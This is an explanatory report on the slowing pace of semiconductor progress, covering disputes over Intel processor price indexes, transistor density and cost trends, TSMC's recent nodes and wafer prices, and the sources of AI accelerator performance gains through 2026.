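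Both sides agree that Intel changed how it set its list prices. Within a year of launch, it cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20 percent of later ones.

The official index depended on those price cuts. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i3-2100 processor, which Intel listed at $120 from its launch in 2011 until it left the market in 2013. Its replacement, the i3-3210, was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. But because neither model's price changed, an index that follows individual models would record no fall.

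### One measure of quality or many?

Byrne and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing different models at the same level of performance. For each pair of consecutive years, they fitted the equation

ln P = a + b ln S + d × D + error,

where P is a chip's list price and S is its SPEC speed score, averaged across the integer and floating-point tests. D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so d measures how much the price changed for a chip of given speed. If d is −0.545, for example, prices fell by 42 percent. They linked the yearly changes into an index.

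Byrne and colleagues used prices only from each chip's first year on sale. Intel might have been giving large buyers bigger discounts on older chips, in which case the later list prices were not what those buyers paid. If the list prices were real, older chips were becoming poor value and presumably sold in small numbers, so they should count for less. Byrne and colleagues also noted that list prices of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, even before adjusting for better performance.

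Flamm replied that a speed score leaves out other things that affect a chip's price, such as built-in graphics, power use and manufacturing cost. If these change along with speed, an equation that uses only speed gives the wrong price trend. In Flamm's invented example, the price of a chip of constant quality fell by $10, but such an equation put the fall at $75.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official index, tested the objection on real prices. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, first reproduced the result of Byrne and colleagues and then changed the measures of quality:

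| Measures of quality | Annual fall in price, 2009–13 | Price variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | 45% | 65% |
| SPEC throughput score | 30% | 84% |
| Both scores and seven chip characteristics | 9% | 96% |

They also tried all 512 combinations of the nine variables. The average fall was 14 percent a year, and using the speed score alone gave the largest fall.

The speed score doesn't measure throughput. Three Intel chips scored from 71 to 73 on speed but cost $117, $339 and $999. The two more expensive chips had more cores and larger caches, and their throughput scores were much higher.

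The equation with only the speed score attributes the value of such features to speed. In Sawyer and So's version, b is about 2.9, so a chip with a 10 percent higher score cost about 30 percent more. With speed valued this highly, if next year's chips were 17 percent faster at the same price, that would count as a price fall of about 36 percent. This makes the 42 percent estimate hard to accept.

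### Flamm's own index

Flamm's alternative index uses all the desktop chips on Intel's price lists and adjusts for clock rate, number of cores, cache, memory bandwidth, graphics, power and several other features. The index fell by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, by 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, and by 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

Byrne and colleagues objected that lists of characteristics miss improvements in design. Clock rate was a good guide to speed until 2004, but speed then kept rising even though clock rate did not. Their own index also slowed sharply when they used characteristics instead of SPEC scores.

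Flamm partly met this objection by giving each microarchitecture its own baseline price. But the index compares each price list only with the next, usually a month later, so when chips with a new microarchitecture first appear, their baseline absorbs any improvement in value over older chips. The measured price change then comes only from microarchitectures already on sale, whose prices Intel had largely stopped cutting. Flamm's index therefore probably understates the fall after 2010.

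Sawyer and So's preferred method avoids these separate baselines. They compare chips across consecutive quarters, always include a performance score from a different benchmark, PassMark, and choose the other variables by how well they predict prices that were not used to fit the model. By this method, prices fell by about 11 percent a year from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2017, with the decline slowing from about 26 percent a year until the end of 2010 to 6.5 percent a year after that. The Bureau adopted the method for desktop chips in January 2018.

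A simpler calculation gives a similar result. In Adams and Sawyer's data, the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11.5 percent a year. Because chip prices were roughly constant, the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 10 percent a year. But extra cores raise PassMark scores, so someone who runs one program at a time gained less than the scores suggest.

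### What remains unsettled

Only Intel and its customers know what the big computer makers paid for processors, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Flamm compared list prices with internet retail prices for 163 processor models from 2000 to 2010 and found no change in the relationship after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices don't show the discounts given to large buyers. They cited a report that Intel paid Dell alone $4.3 billion in rebates in 2003–07.

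Hidden discounts could also undermine the method of Byrne and colleagues, which uses only first-year prices. That method works if discounts on new chips stay about the same over time. Flamm noted that European antitrust investigators had found heavy discounts even on the newest chips before 2006. If Intel reduced those discounts as the antitrust cases went on, the prices large buyers paid fell more slowly than list prices.

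According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why computer prices had fallen so slowly if processor prices were still falling fast. They suspected that the official index for computers might also be inaccurate.

Better statistics can only partly narrow the range of estimates. Adams and Sawyer tested several formulas on simulated chip prices and concluded that none could be said to give the one true rate without further assumptions about buyers or producers. The samples are also small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based one quarterly estimate for desktop chips on 81 observations and found a price rise of 0.7 percent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

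The evidence favours a real slowdown. Prices fell by roughly 10 percent a year in the 2010s, though unrecorded discounts could change that figure. Technology may not be the only cause. From about 2010, Intel set out to raise its profit margins, when AMD had become a much weaker rival. If Intel's markups rose as a result, its prices fell more slowly than its costs.

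## Transistor density and cost: uneven growth, and a slower pace since 2014

Transistor density and the cost of making a transistor measure the technology more directly than prices do. Neither has improved at one steady rate, and both have improved much more slowly since about 2014.

### Six waves, or a few changes of slope?

Burg and Ausubel compiled their density series from Fairchild and Intel chips, with one point a year and so at most 55 points. They fitted two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with a break in 1973, and found doubling times of 17 months before the break and 33 months after it.

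They rejected the two lines because the errors followed a pattern, whereas a good model's errors look random. Chips denser than the line predicted usually had neighbours that were also denser than predicted, and every point since 1999 lies well above the line. The typical size of the errors also changed over time.

Their alternative adds together several S-shaped (logistic) curves of the form

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ))).

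Each curve grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its final height K in year τ, and then levels off. One version of the model has two curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and another has six. Burg and Ausubel describe a typical wave as a rise of at least tenfold in about six years, followed by at least three years of almost no growth.

| Wave midpoint | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the wave | Plateau, transistors per mm² | Rise over the previous plateau | Invention they link to it |
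|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – | Planar transistor, photolithography |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19-fold | MOS transistor |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8-fold | Silicon gate |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11-fold | None clearly assigned |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22-fold | Intel's 486 processor |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 13-fold | Deep-ultraviolet laser lithography |

The value for the last plateau is the middle of its published range, because the published central value falls outside that range and is evidently a misprint.

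More curves will always fit better, so Burg and Ausubel compared the models with a score that penalises complexity, the corrected Akaike information criterion:

score = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1).

L is the likelihood of the data under the model, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The two straight lines scored −26, the two S-curves −40 and the six waves −46. By the usual interpretation, the gap of 6 between the last two scores means that the data support the six waves about 20 times as strongly as the two S-curves (e^(6/2) ≈ 20).

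The six-wave model scored better despite a heavy penalty for its 18 parameters, three for each wave. That penalty is about 55 if there are 55 data points, compared with 11 for the two lines, which have about five parameters. But the penalty doesn't account for the search that produced the waves. Burg and Ausubel found their starting values with an algorithm that looked for fast growth followed by at least four nearly flat years, and they set it to prefer flat stretches, so the plateaus are partly a product of the method.

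They also left out an obvious alternative, which is to add a third straight line. If new nodes began arriving every two years in the mid-1990s, density should have risen above the old line soon afterwards, and the points since 1999 do lie above it. A third line would allow for this with two or three extra parameters instead of 13.

Some of the unevenness may come from following one company, Intel. The longest gap between midpoints, from 1980 to 1991, includes its departure from the DRAM business and the years when its manufacturing fell behind. Density also jumps when products on a new node launch, so a flat year or two between launches is normal, but that is too short to produce waves about eight years apart.

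Changes in what Intel put on its chips could affect average density for longer. The 1999 wave came when Intel was adding densely packed cache to its processors, which raises their average density even if manufacturing stays the same. The data are good evidence that density grew unevenly, but much weaker evidence that it grew in six separate waves.

Most of the inventions in the table are ways of building transistors or printing circuits, the 486 is a product, and none is a design tool. The absence of design tools proves little, because Burg and Ausubel matched inventions to waves by date and offered the list only as a brief tour. They also assigned the 486 to the wave centred on 1999, which is doubtful because it came out in 1989, close to the 1991 wave.

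In 2021 they expected another wave of growth soon, and perhaps one more before density levelled off. The best phone processors of 2020 were about ten times as dense as chips at the last plateau, but they are weak evidence of a seventh wave because other companies made them and density gains have since become smaller.

### Why node names are no longer lengths

Another measure of density doesn't depend on what designers put on a chip. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates roughly the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the smallest distance between neighbouring wires by the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Density measured this way doubled every 2.2 years from the 350-nanometre node of 1994 to the 90-nanometre node of 2002. The pace then slowed slightly up to 2009. A new kind of transistor then kept the trend going for about another decade.

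That new transistor also removed what remained of the link between a node's name and a physical length. In the older, flat transistor, current flows through a channel in the silicon surface, under the gate. Gate length was a fair indicator of the transistor's size, and the numbers in node names fell at roughly the same rate as gate length even after the two stopped matching.

In 2012, at its 22-nanometre node, Intel turned the transistor's channel on its side to form a thin fin with the gate wrapped around it. The area of this "finFET" depends on the height, width and spacing of its fins as well as the length of its gate, so no single length describes its size.

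Manufacturers kept reducing the number in each new node's name by about 30 percent anyway. If the names were real lengths, going from 3 to 2 nanometres would raise density 2.25-fold. TSMC lists a 1.15-fold increase for a mixed chip between N3E, its main 3-nanometre node, and N2P, an improved 2-nanometre node.

Node names are also a poor way to compare chips from different companies. Flamm noted that the "10-nanometre" node TSMC was using in 2017 was widely seen in the industry as only half a step beyond Intel's 14-nanometre one. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* recommends comparing transistors per square millimetre for a stated mix of circuits, and cites an estimate of about 313 million for the densest logic at 2 nanometres.

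### Intel's two versions of its costs

In 2015, Intel gave shareholders a chart breaking down its cost per transistor, with all figures scaled to equal 1 at the 130-nanometre node to hide the dollar amounts. Flamm read the values off the chart and compared them with those in a chart Intel had shown in 2012.

| Node | First product | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor | Annual fall in cost since last node, 2015 chart | Same, 2012 chart |
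|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 12% | 32% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 16% | 30% |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 18% | 28% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 14% | 18% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 13% | 18% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 19% | – |

According to the 2015 figures, the cost of a transistor fell by about 15 percent a year from 2001 to 2014. The decline was limited by area per transistor, which shrank by only 38 percent at each node up to 22 nanometres, rather than by half, mainly because processors needed increasingly complex wiring. Rising processing costs also limited the decline, and manufacturers did not offset them by moving to larger wafers, as they usually had. In 2005 Intel expected to move from 300- to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre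 node, but it never did.

The two charts give different figures for Intel's past costs. In the 2012 chart, the cost per transistor fell by around 30 percent a year until 2007 and by 18 percent a year after that. In the 2015 chart, it never fell by as much as 20 percent a year, and the fastest fall is the most recent. By 22 nanometres, a transistor cost 11 percent of its 90-nanometre level in the 2012 chart and 26 percent in the 2015 chart. The change from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers could explain the difference at 90 nanometres but not at the later nodes.

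Flamm thought the most likely explanation was that Intel had changed its definition of density. Intel used to publish the actual size and transistor count of many of its processors. It later adopted a formula based on two standard circuits, a simple logic gate with a weight of 0.6 and a storage circuit with a weight of 0.4. The formula leaves out the extra space real chips need for wiring. Flamm also found it suspicious that area shrank by exactly 38 percent five times in a row, which looks more like a long-run trend than a set of measurements.

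The 2015 chart is therefore weak evidence that costs were falling faster at 14 nanometres. But both versions show costs falling through 2012, long after growth in single-processor speed had slowed.

### Five years to the next node

Intel had built its product schedule around the two-year cycle. Under this schedule, which it called "tick-tock" from 2007, Intel moved its existing microarchitecture to a new node one year and introduced a new microarchitecture on the same node the next. Intel's 14-nanometre processors arrived in 2014, and the company acknowledged in its 2016 annual report that tick-tock was over. Its first commercial 10-nanometre processors shipped in 2019, more than five years after the 14-nanometre ones.

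The delay to Intel's 10-nanometre node hardly changes the size of the improvement, but it greatly reduces the annual rate. In 2015 Intel forecast that a transistor would cost 41 percent less at 10 nanometres than at 14. If the new node had arrived in late 2017, as planned, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 21 percent a year. Using the actual date, and assuming the forecast was otherwise right, Flamm calculated a fall of 9.7 percent a year.

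Intel's rivals kept advancing during its delay, so the delay overstates the slowdown for the industry as a whole. But fewer companies were still developing smaller nodes. When GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre node in August 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were left developing logic nodes below 10 nanometres.

### Density since 2020

TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), now sets the pace. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's 5-nanometre node, N5, was in high-volume production by early 2020. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*, TSMC marked the start of volume production at 3 nanometres on 29 December 2022. The 2-nanometre node, N2, followed in late 2025. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* says TSMC is trying to keep a two-year cycle, but the last two intervals have each been about three years.

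The gain at each node has also shrunk:

| TSMC node | Volume production | Compared with | Gain in logic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.8-fold |
| N3 | end of 2022 | N5 | 1.7-fold |
| N3E | late 2023 | N5 | 1.6-fold |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 1.2-fold |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 1.23-fold |
| A13 | 2029 (planned) | A14 | 1.06-fold |

Logic density rose at most 1.92-fold from N5 to N2, via N3E, in nearly six years. That is a doubling time of about six years, compared with 2.2 years in 1994–2002. The N5 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*, and the 3-nanometre figures come from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*.

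Whole chips have gained less density than their logic circuits, because memory has almost stopped shrinking. N3's memory cell is only 5 percent smaller than N5's, and N3E's is the same size as N5's. AnandTech gave a rule of thumb that a modern chip is 70 percent memory and 30 percent logic. Moving such a chip from N5 to N3E leaves the memory unchanged and shrinks the logic to 0.625 of its area, so the whole chip shrinks to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625, or 0.89, of its original area, a reduction of only 11 percent.

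Fukuzaki, in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, traces the gap between logic and memory back to 2018. Engineers had found that they could build logic circuits with fewer fins, which made each circuit smaller even when the fins themselves were not shrinking much. They did this by adapting the circuit design and the manufacturing process to each other. They couldn't do the same with memory cells. The method is limited because a finFET needs at least one fin.

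Extreme ultraviolet light did not restore the old pace either. TSMC first used it in an improved version of its 7-nanometre node. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light it replaced, so it can print much finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and each costs more than $100 million. TSMC's N3 node was expensive partly because it exposed some layers twice with this light. TSMC expected most customers to choose the slightly less dense N3E instead.

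Counting nodes would now overstate progress, because many new nodes are small revisions. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC plans a new node every year for phones and personal devices, and one every two years for AI and other heavy computing. TSMC (2026) announced that A13 would take up 6 percent less area than A14, and that N2U, due in 2028, would raise logic density by 2 to 3 percent over N2P. Its A16 node for AI chips, which TSMC expects to produce in volume in 2027, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and raises chip density by at most 10 percent.

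Samsung and Intel have not moved faster than TSMC. TechInsights reported that Samsung's 3-nanometre node had slipped into 2023, though Samsung introduced a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides before TSMC, which adopted this design at 2 nanometres. Liang's *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* reported that both companies were making progress on their own 2-nanometre processes in January 2026, but that a smaller share of their chips worked than of TSMC's. Intel plans to use a more advanced and more expensive type of extreme ultraviolet machine from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC has no plans to use one through 2029.

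The industry's own forecast does not include a recovery in ordinary transistor shrinking. Soft Machines describes the 2023 edition of the IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the successor to the earlier industry road map. The 2023 edition forecasts a node in 2031 that stacks one transistor on top of another, which would roughly double density. After that, it shows no further reduction in dimensions, and manufacturers would raise density by stacking more layers of circuits.

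Flamm noted that Micron and other makers of flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, had already stopped shrinking their cells at around 16 nanometres and begun stacking them vertically because it was cheaper.

### Does a new node still make transistors cheaper?

Doubts about cost began before Intel's delays. Around 2012, companies that design chips but pay foundries to make them, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, complained that their costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres from 2011 to 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres. In 2017 Intel still told investors that its own cost per transistor was falling faster than before, but it appears to have stopped publishing such figures after that.

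Both accounts could be true, because Intel made far more copies of each design. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, which Flamm put at $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A 14-nanometre set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer if it is spread over 5,000 wafers. If it is spread over only 500, it adds $20,000 to $36,000, several times the $6,000 to $10,000 Flamm estimated for making the wafer itself. A new node could therefore lower Intel's cost per transistor while raising a small customer's.

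Foundries publish very little about their costs. A post on the site of the design-software company Cadence describes a conference talk by Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM, who pointed out that all the graphs of rising cost came from a single report based on a model.

In 2023 Milind Shah of Google, a large chip buyer, supported the sceptics, telling a conference that cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometres and stayed flat in later generations. Zvi Or-Bach, who reported the remark in Semiconductor Digest, had made the same argument in 2014, but he runs a company that promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors.

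DRAM prices also stopped falling. In the Bank of Korea export index that Flamm used, they fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. Slower technical progress is probably not the whole explanation, because DRAM prices swing with supply and only a few makers were left by then.

For TSMC's 2-nanometre node, the answer depends on which reported wafer price is right. Design & Reuse put a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and expected a 2-nanometre one to cost at least $30,000. PhoneArena relayed a later report of a rise of only 10 to 20 percent, to between $22,000 and $24,000. Dividing the change in wafer price by the gain in density gives the change in price per transistor:

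| Rise in wafer price, 3 nm to 2 nm | Mixed chip (1.15 times as dense) | Logic only (1.2 times as dense) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4% | −8% |
| 20% | +4% | no change |
| 50% | +30% | +25% |

Even the lowest reported figure implies a much smaller saving than a new node used to bring. The calculation ignores defects, which could further raise the price of a working transistor while a node is new.

In Bajarin's (2026) model of large AI chips, which allows for defects, the cost of a billion transistors stayed roughly flat up to N3E and then rose, reaching around $11 at A16, compared with about $5.40 at N5 (*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*). The model is proprietary, and Bajarin trusts the direction more than the exact level. One reason for the rise is the cost of factories. Bajarin estimated that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and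 A16. The N5 estimate may be too high, since SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC's first N5 plants cost about $17 billion for more than 80,000 wafers a month. A lower N5 figure would make the increase steeper.

A longer comparison gives the best case for continued progress. TSMC reports a threefold gain in logic density from 16 to 7 nanometres. Combined with later gains, that makes N2 logic about ten times as dense as 16-nanometre logic. According to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, a wafer cost less than $5,000 ten years earlier. If that was the price at 16 nanometres, a $30,000 N2 wafer costs at least six times as much, and a logic transistor could be up to about 40 percent cheaper. That is a price drop of at most 5 percent a year over the decade, and the gain was smaller for a whole chip, which includes memory.

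Prices may rise even on existing nodes. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its basic prices on advanced nodes by 5 to 10 percent in 2027, and to charge another 10 to 15 percent for extra capacity for chips used in heavy computing. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of price increases.

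*TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) attributes TSMC's planned price increase to more expensive materials and equipment and to new plants in the United States, Japan and Germany. The surcharge for extra capacity suggests that strong demand from AI companies is another cause. To the extent that demand is responsible, the price of a transistor could fall again once supply catches up, even if transistors don't get smaller.

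## AI chips since 2012: fast gains from specialised designs

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor density. Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that the company's latest chip ran AI models 1,000 times as fast as its chip of ten years earlier. That is roughly a doubling every year, the rate Moore forecast in 1965.

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Google, Amazon and others design chips specifically for this work. All these chips are called AI accelerators.

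### What counts as one operation

Chip makers state an accelerator's speed as the peak number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, but those operations now use numbers with fewer bits. Graphics needs 32-bit numbers, while neural networks can work with much less precise ones, so newer chips have added 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, the last of which can represent only 16 different values.

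In 2017 Nvidia also gave its chips tensor cores, which multiply two small matrices with a single instruction.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps a dataset of over 180 accelerators, compiled mainly from manufacturers' datasheets. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) used an earlier version to estimate growth at a fixed 16-bit format, treating the gains from tensor cores as extra. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 Nvidia GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and used tensor-core speeds wherever a chip had them. It also analysed "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which compares chips at the smallest number format each one supports.

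| What is compared | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, without tensor cores | 36% | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| 16-bit operations, with tensor cores | 62% | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 32-bit operations, with tensor cores | 51% | 1.7 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 64-bit operations, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.1 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
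| 64-bit operations, chips with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.8 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Huang's law, from 16 bits in 2016 to 4 bits in 2024 | 138% | 0.8 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

Measured in a fixed number format and without tensor cores, accelerators improved by 36 percent a year. This is slightly slower than a doubling every two years and well below the 52 percent a year of the fastest processors from 1986 to 2003. The new acceleration appears only when the measurement includes tensor cores or smaller number formats.

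Del Sozzo and colleagues had a good reason to include tensor cores, because these take up chip area that Nvidia could have used for conventional units. But their 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware. A single doubling from this change of format would add only about 4 percent a year over 18 years, so most of the growth has other causes.

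Huang's law is much further from a like-for-like comparison. It compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in 2024. The 2024 figure also applies only when half the numbers in one matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip. Using 16-bit operations for both years divides the 2024 figure by four, and using a matrix without those zeros halves it again. This reduces the thousandfold gain to about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year.

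### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally's chart starts with the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations a second. It ends with the H100 of 2022, at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended it to the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations. Both versions split the gain into factors that multiply together:

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share of that gain, on a logarithmic scale | K20X to B200 |
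|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16-fold | 40% | 32-fold |
| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 37% | 12.5-fold |
| Manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 13% | 3-fold |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 10% | 2-fold |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | – | – | 2-fold |
| Total | 1,000-fold | 100% | 4,800-fold |

Smaller number formats save energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. That means 1,024 pairs of bits for two 32-bit numbers, but only 64 for two 8-bit numbers. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so it can do more operations per second when each one uses less energy.

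**Complex instructions** use less energy per operation because each one does more arithmetic. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its inputs. One 16-bit multiplication and addition then takes only 1.5 picojoules, so each of the two operations uses almost 16 picojoules in total. The first tensor-core instruction did 64 multiplications and 64 additions for 110 picojoules. With the same 30 picojoules of overhead, it used 1.1 picojoules per operation, about 14 times less.

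**Skipping zeros** works because developers can set many of a neural network's numbers to zero with little loss of accuracy. If at least two in every group of four are zero, Nvidia's chips since 2020 can skip them and finish in half the time. Programs whose data don't fit this pattern run no faster.

The total gain is more reliable than its division among sources. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed, and Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a doubling as the usual result of halving the number of bits. At that rate, going from 32 to 8 bits would give a fourfold gain. Dally's 16-fold figure reflects the energy saved, and some of it could equally count as a gain from fitting more arithmetic units on the chip.

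Three chips in the middle of the chart give cleaner evidence. Dally (2026), from the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, counts all three as 16-nanometre designs. The P100 of 2016 reached 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The V100 of 2017 used the same format but had tensor cores, and reached 125 trillion. The Q8000 used 8-bit numbers and reached 261 trillion. Nvidia's quoted speed therefore rose 12-fold without a major new manufacturing node.

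### Steps that Nvidia can't repeat

Most of these gains can happen only once. Dally said in the 2026 talk that instruction overhead had fallen to about 11 percent. If that is its share of total energy, eliminating the overhead would allow only about 12 percent more work for the same energy. Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that there is little or no room to shrink them further.

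The fivefold rise in quoted speed from the H100 to the B200 already depended on using more silicon. Halving the number of bits used for each number doubled the speed, and joining two pieces of silicon, each as large as the lithography machine can print, doubled it again. Dally joked that Nvidia had "kind of cheated" by calling the pair one GPU. All other changes account for the remaining factor of 1.25.

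Dally is more optimistic about the gains that remain. In 2024 he expected better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data to make hardware about ten times as efficient. Nvidia's latest 4-bit format is some evidence for this, since it is about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one. But these gains would need new inventions, and past success doesn't guarantee that those will arrive on schedule.

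### How much came from Moore's law?

A 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing in ten years is 9.6 percent a year, or a doubling every 7.6 years. In the 2026 talk, Dally said the 2.5-fold gain is in performance per watt. From the 28-nanometre node to the 4-nanometre node, the distance between wires and the energy used for the same work both fell by slightly less than a factor of three.

Dally's 2.5-fold is best read as a minimum for what manufacturing contributed, because smaller transistors also let designers fit more of them on a chip. TSMC's figures imply that logic density rose 5.4-fold between its 16- and 5-nanometre nodes alone. Nvidia's designers used that space for tensor cores and other arithmetic units, whose benefits Dally counts under formats and instructions. Pillai likewise divided the credit for earlier processors differently from Hennessy and Patterson. Dally's figure also shows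 that shrinking transistors no longer saves much energy.

### Performance per watt and per dollar

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that operations per watt doubled every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of each year's fastest Nvidia chip, using tensor cores, grew by 55 percent a year. For all chips in their sample with known prices, 16-bit operations per dollar grew by 41 percent a year, well below the 62 percent for speed, because newer chips cost more.

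Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold),

with prices adjusted for inflation. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If halving the format doubles the number of operations, the result stays the same, so this measure removes most of the effect of smaller formats.

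Some of that effect remains. Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit score is over 50 percent higher than its 8-bit score. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia did this by replacing many of the chip's 64-bit units with 4- and 6-bit ones.

The estimate is also weak evidence of an acceleration. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 percent a year, uses a different method. The newer series covers only 12 quarters, and most of its growth came from one change of product. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year.

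Markups also affect measured performance per dollar. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at a selling price that includes a high profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If more spending moved to Google's chips, measured progress would speed up without any new technology.

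### What a shortage does to the measure

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and gives most chips a single price, so it misses the price increases of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, although the chip was four years old. Buyers who couldn't get enough new chips were turning to old ones.

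The same H100 therefore did 18 percent less work per dollar than a month earlier. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement of 49 percent a year, that drop cancels about six months of progress. Renting the newer B200 cost $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as the H100. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so it did only about 21 percent more work per dollar. Using purchase prices, Epoch AI estimates that the closely related GB200 does 76 percent more.

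Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reported another increase. The cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent from October. But rental prices are hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53, 29 percent above an index of actual transactions. This gap is larger than the rise in September.

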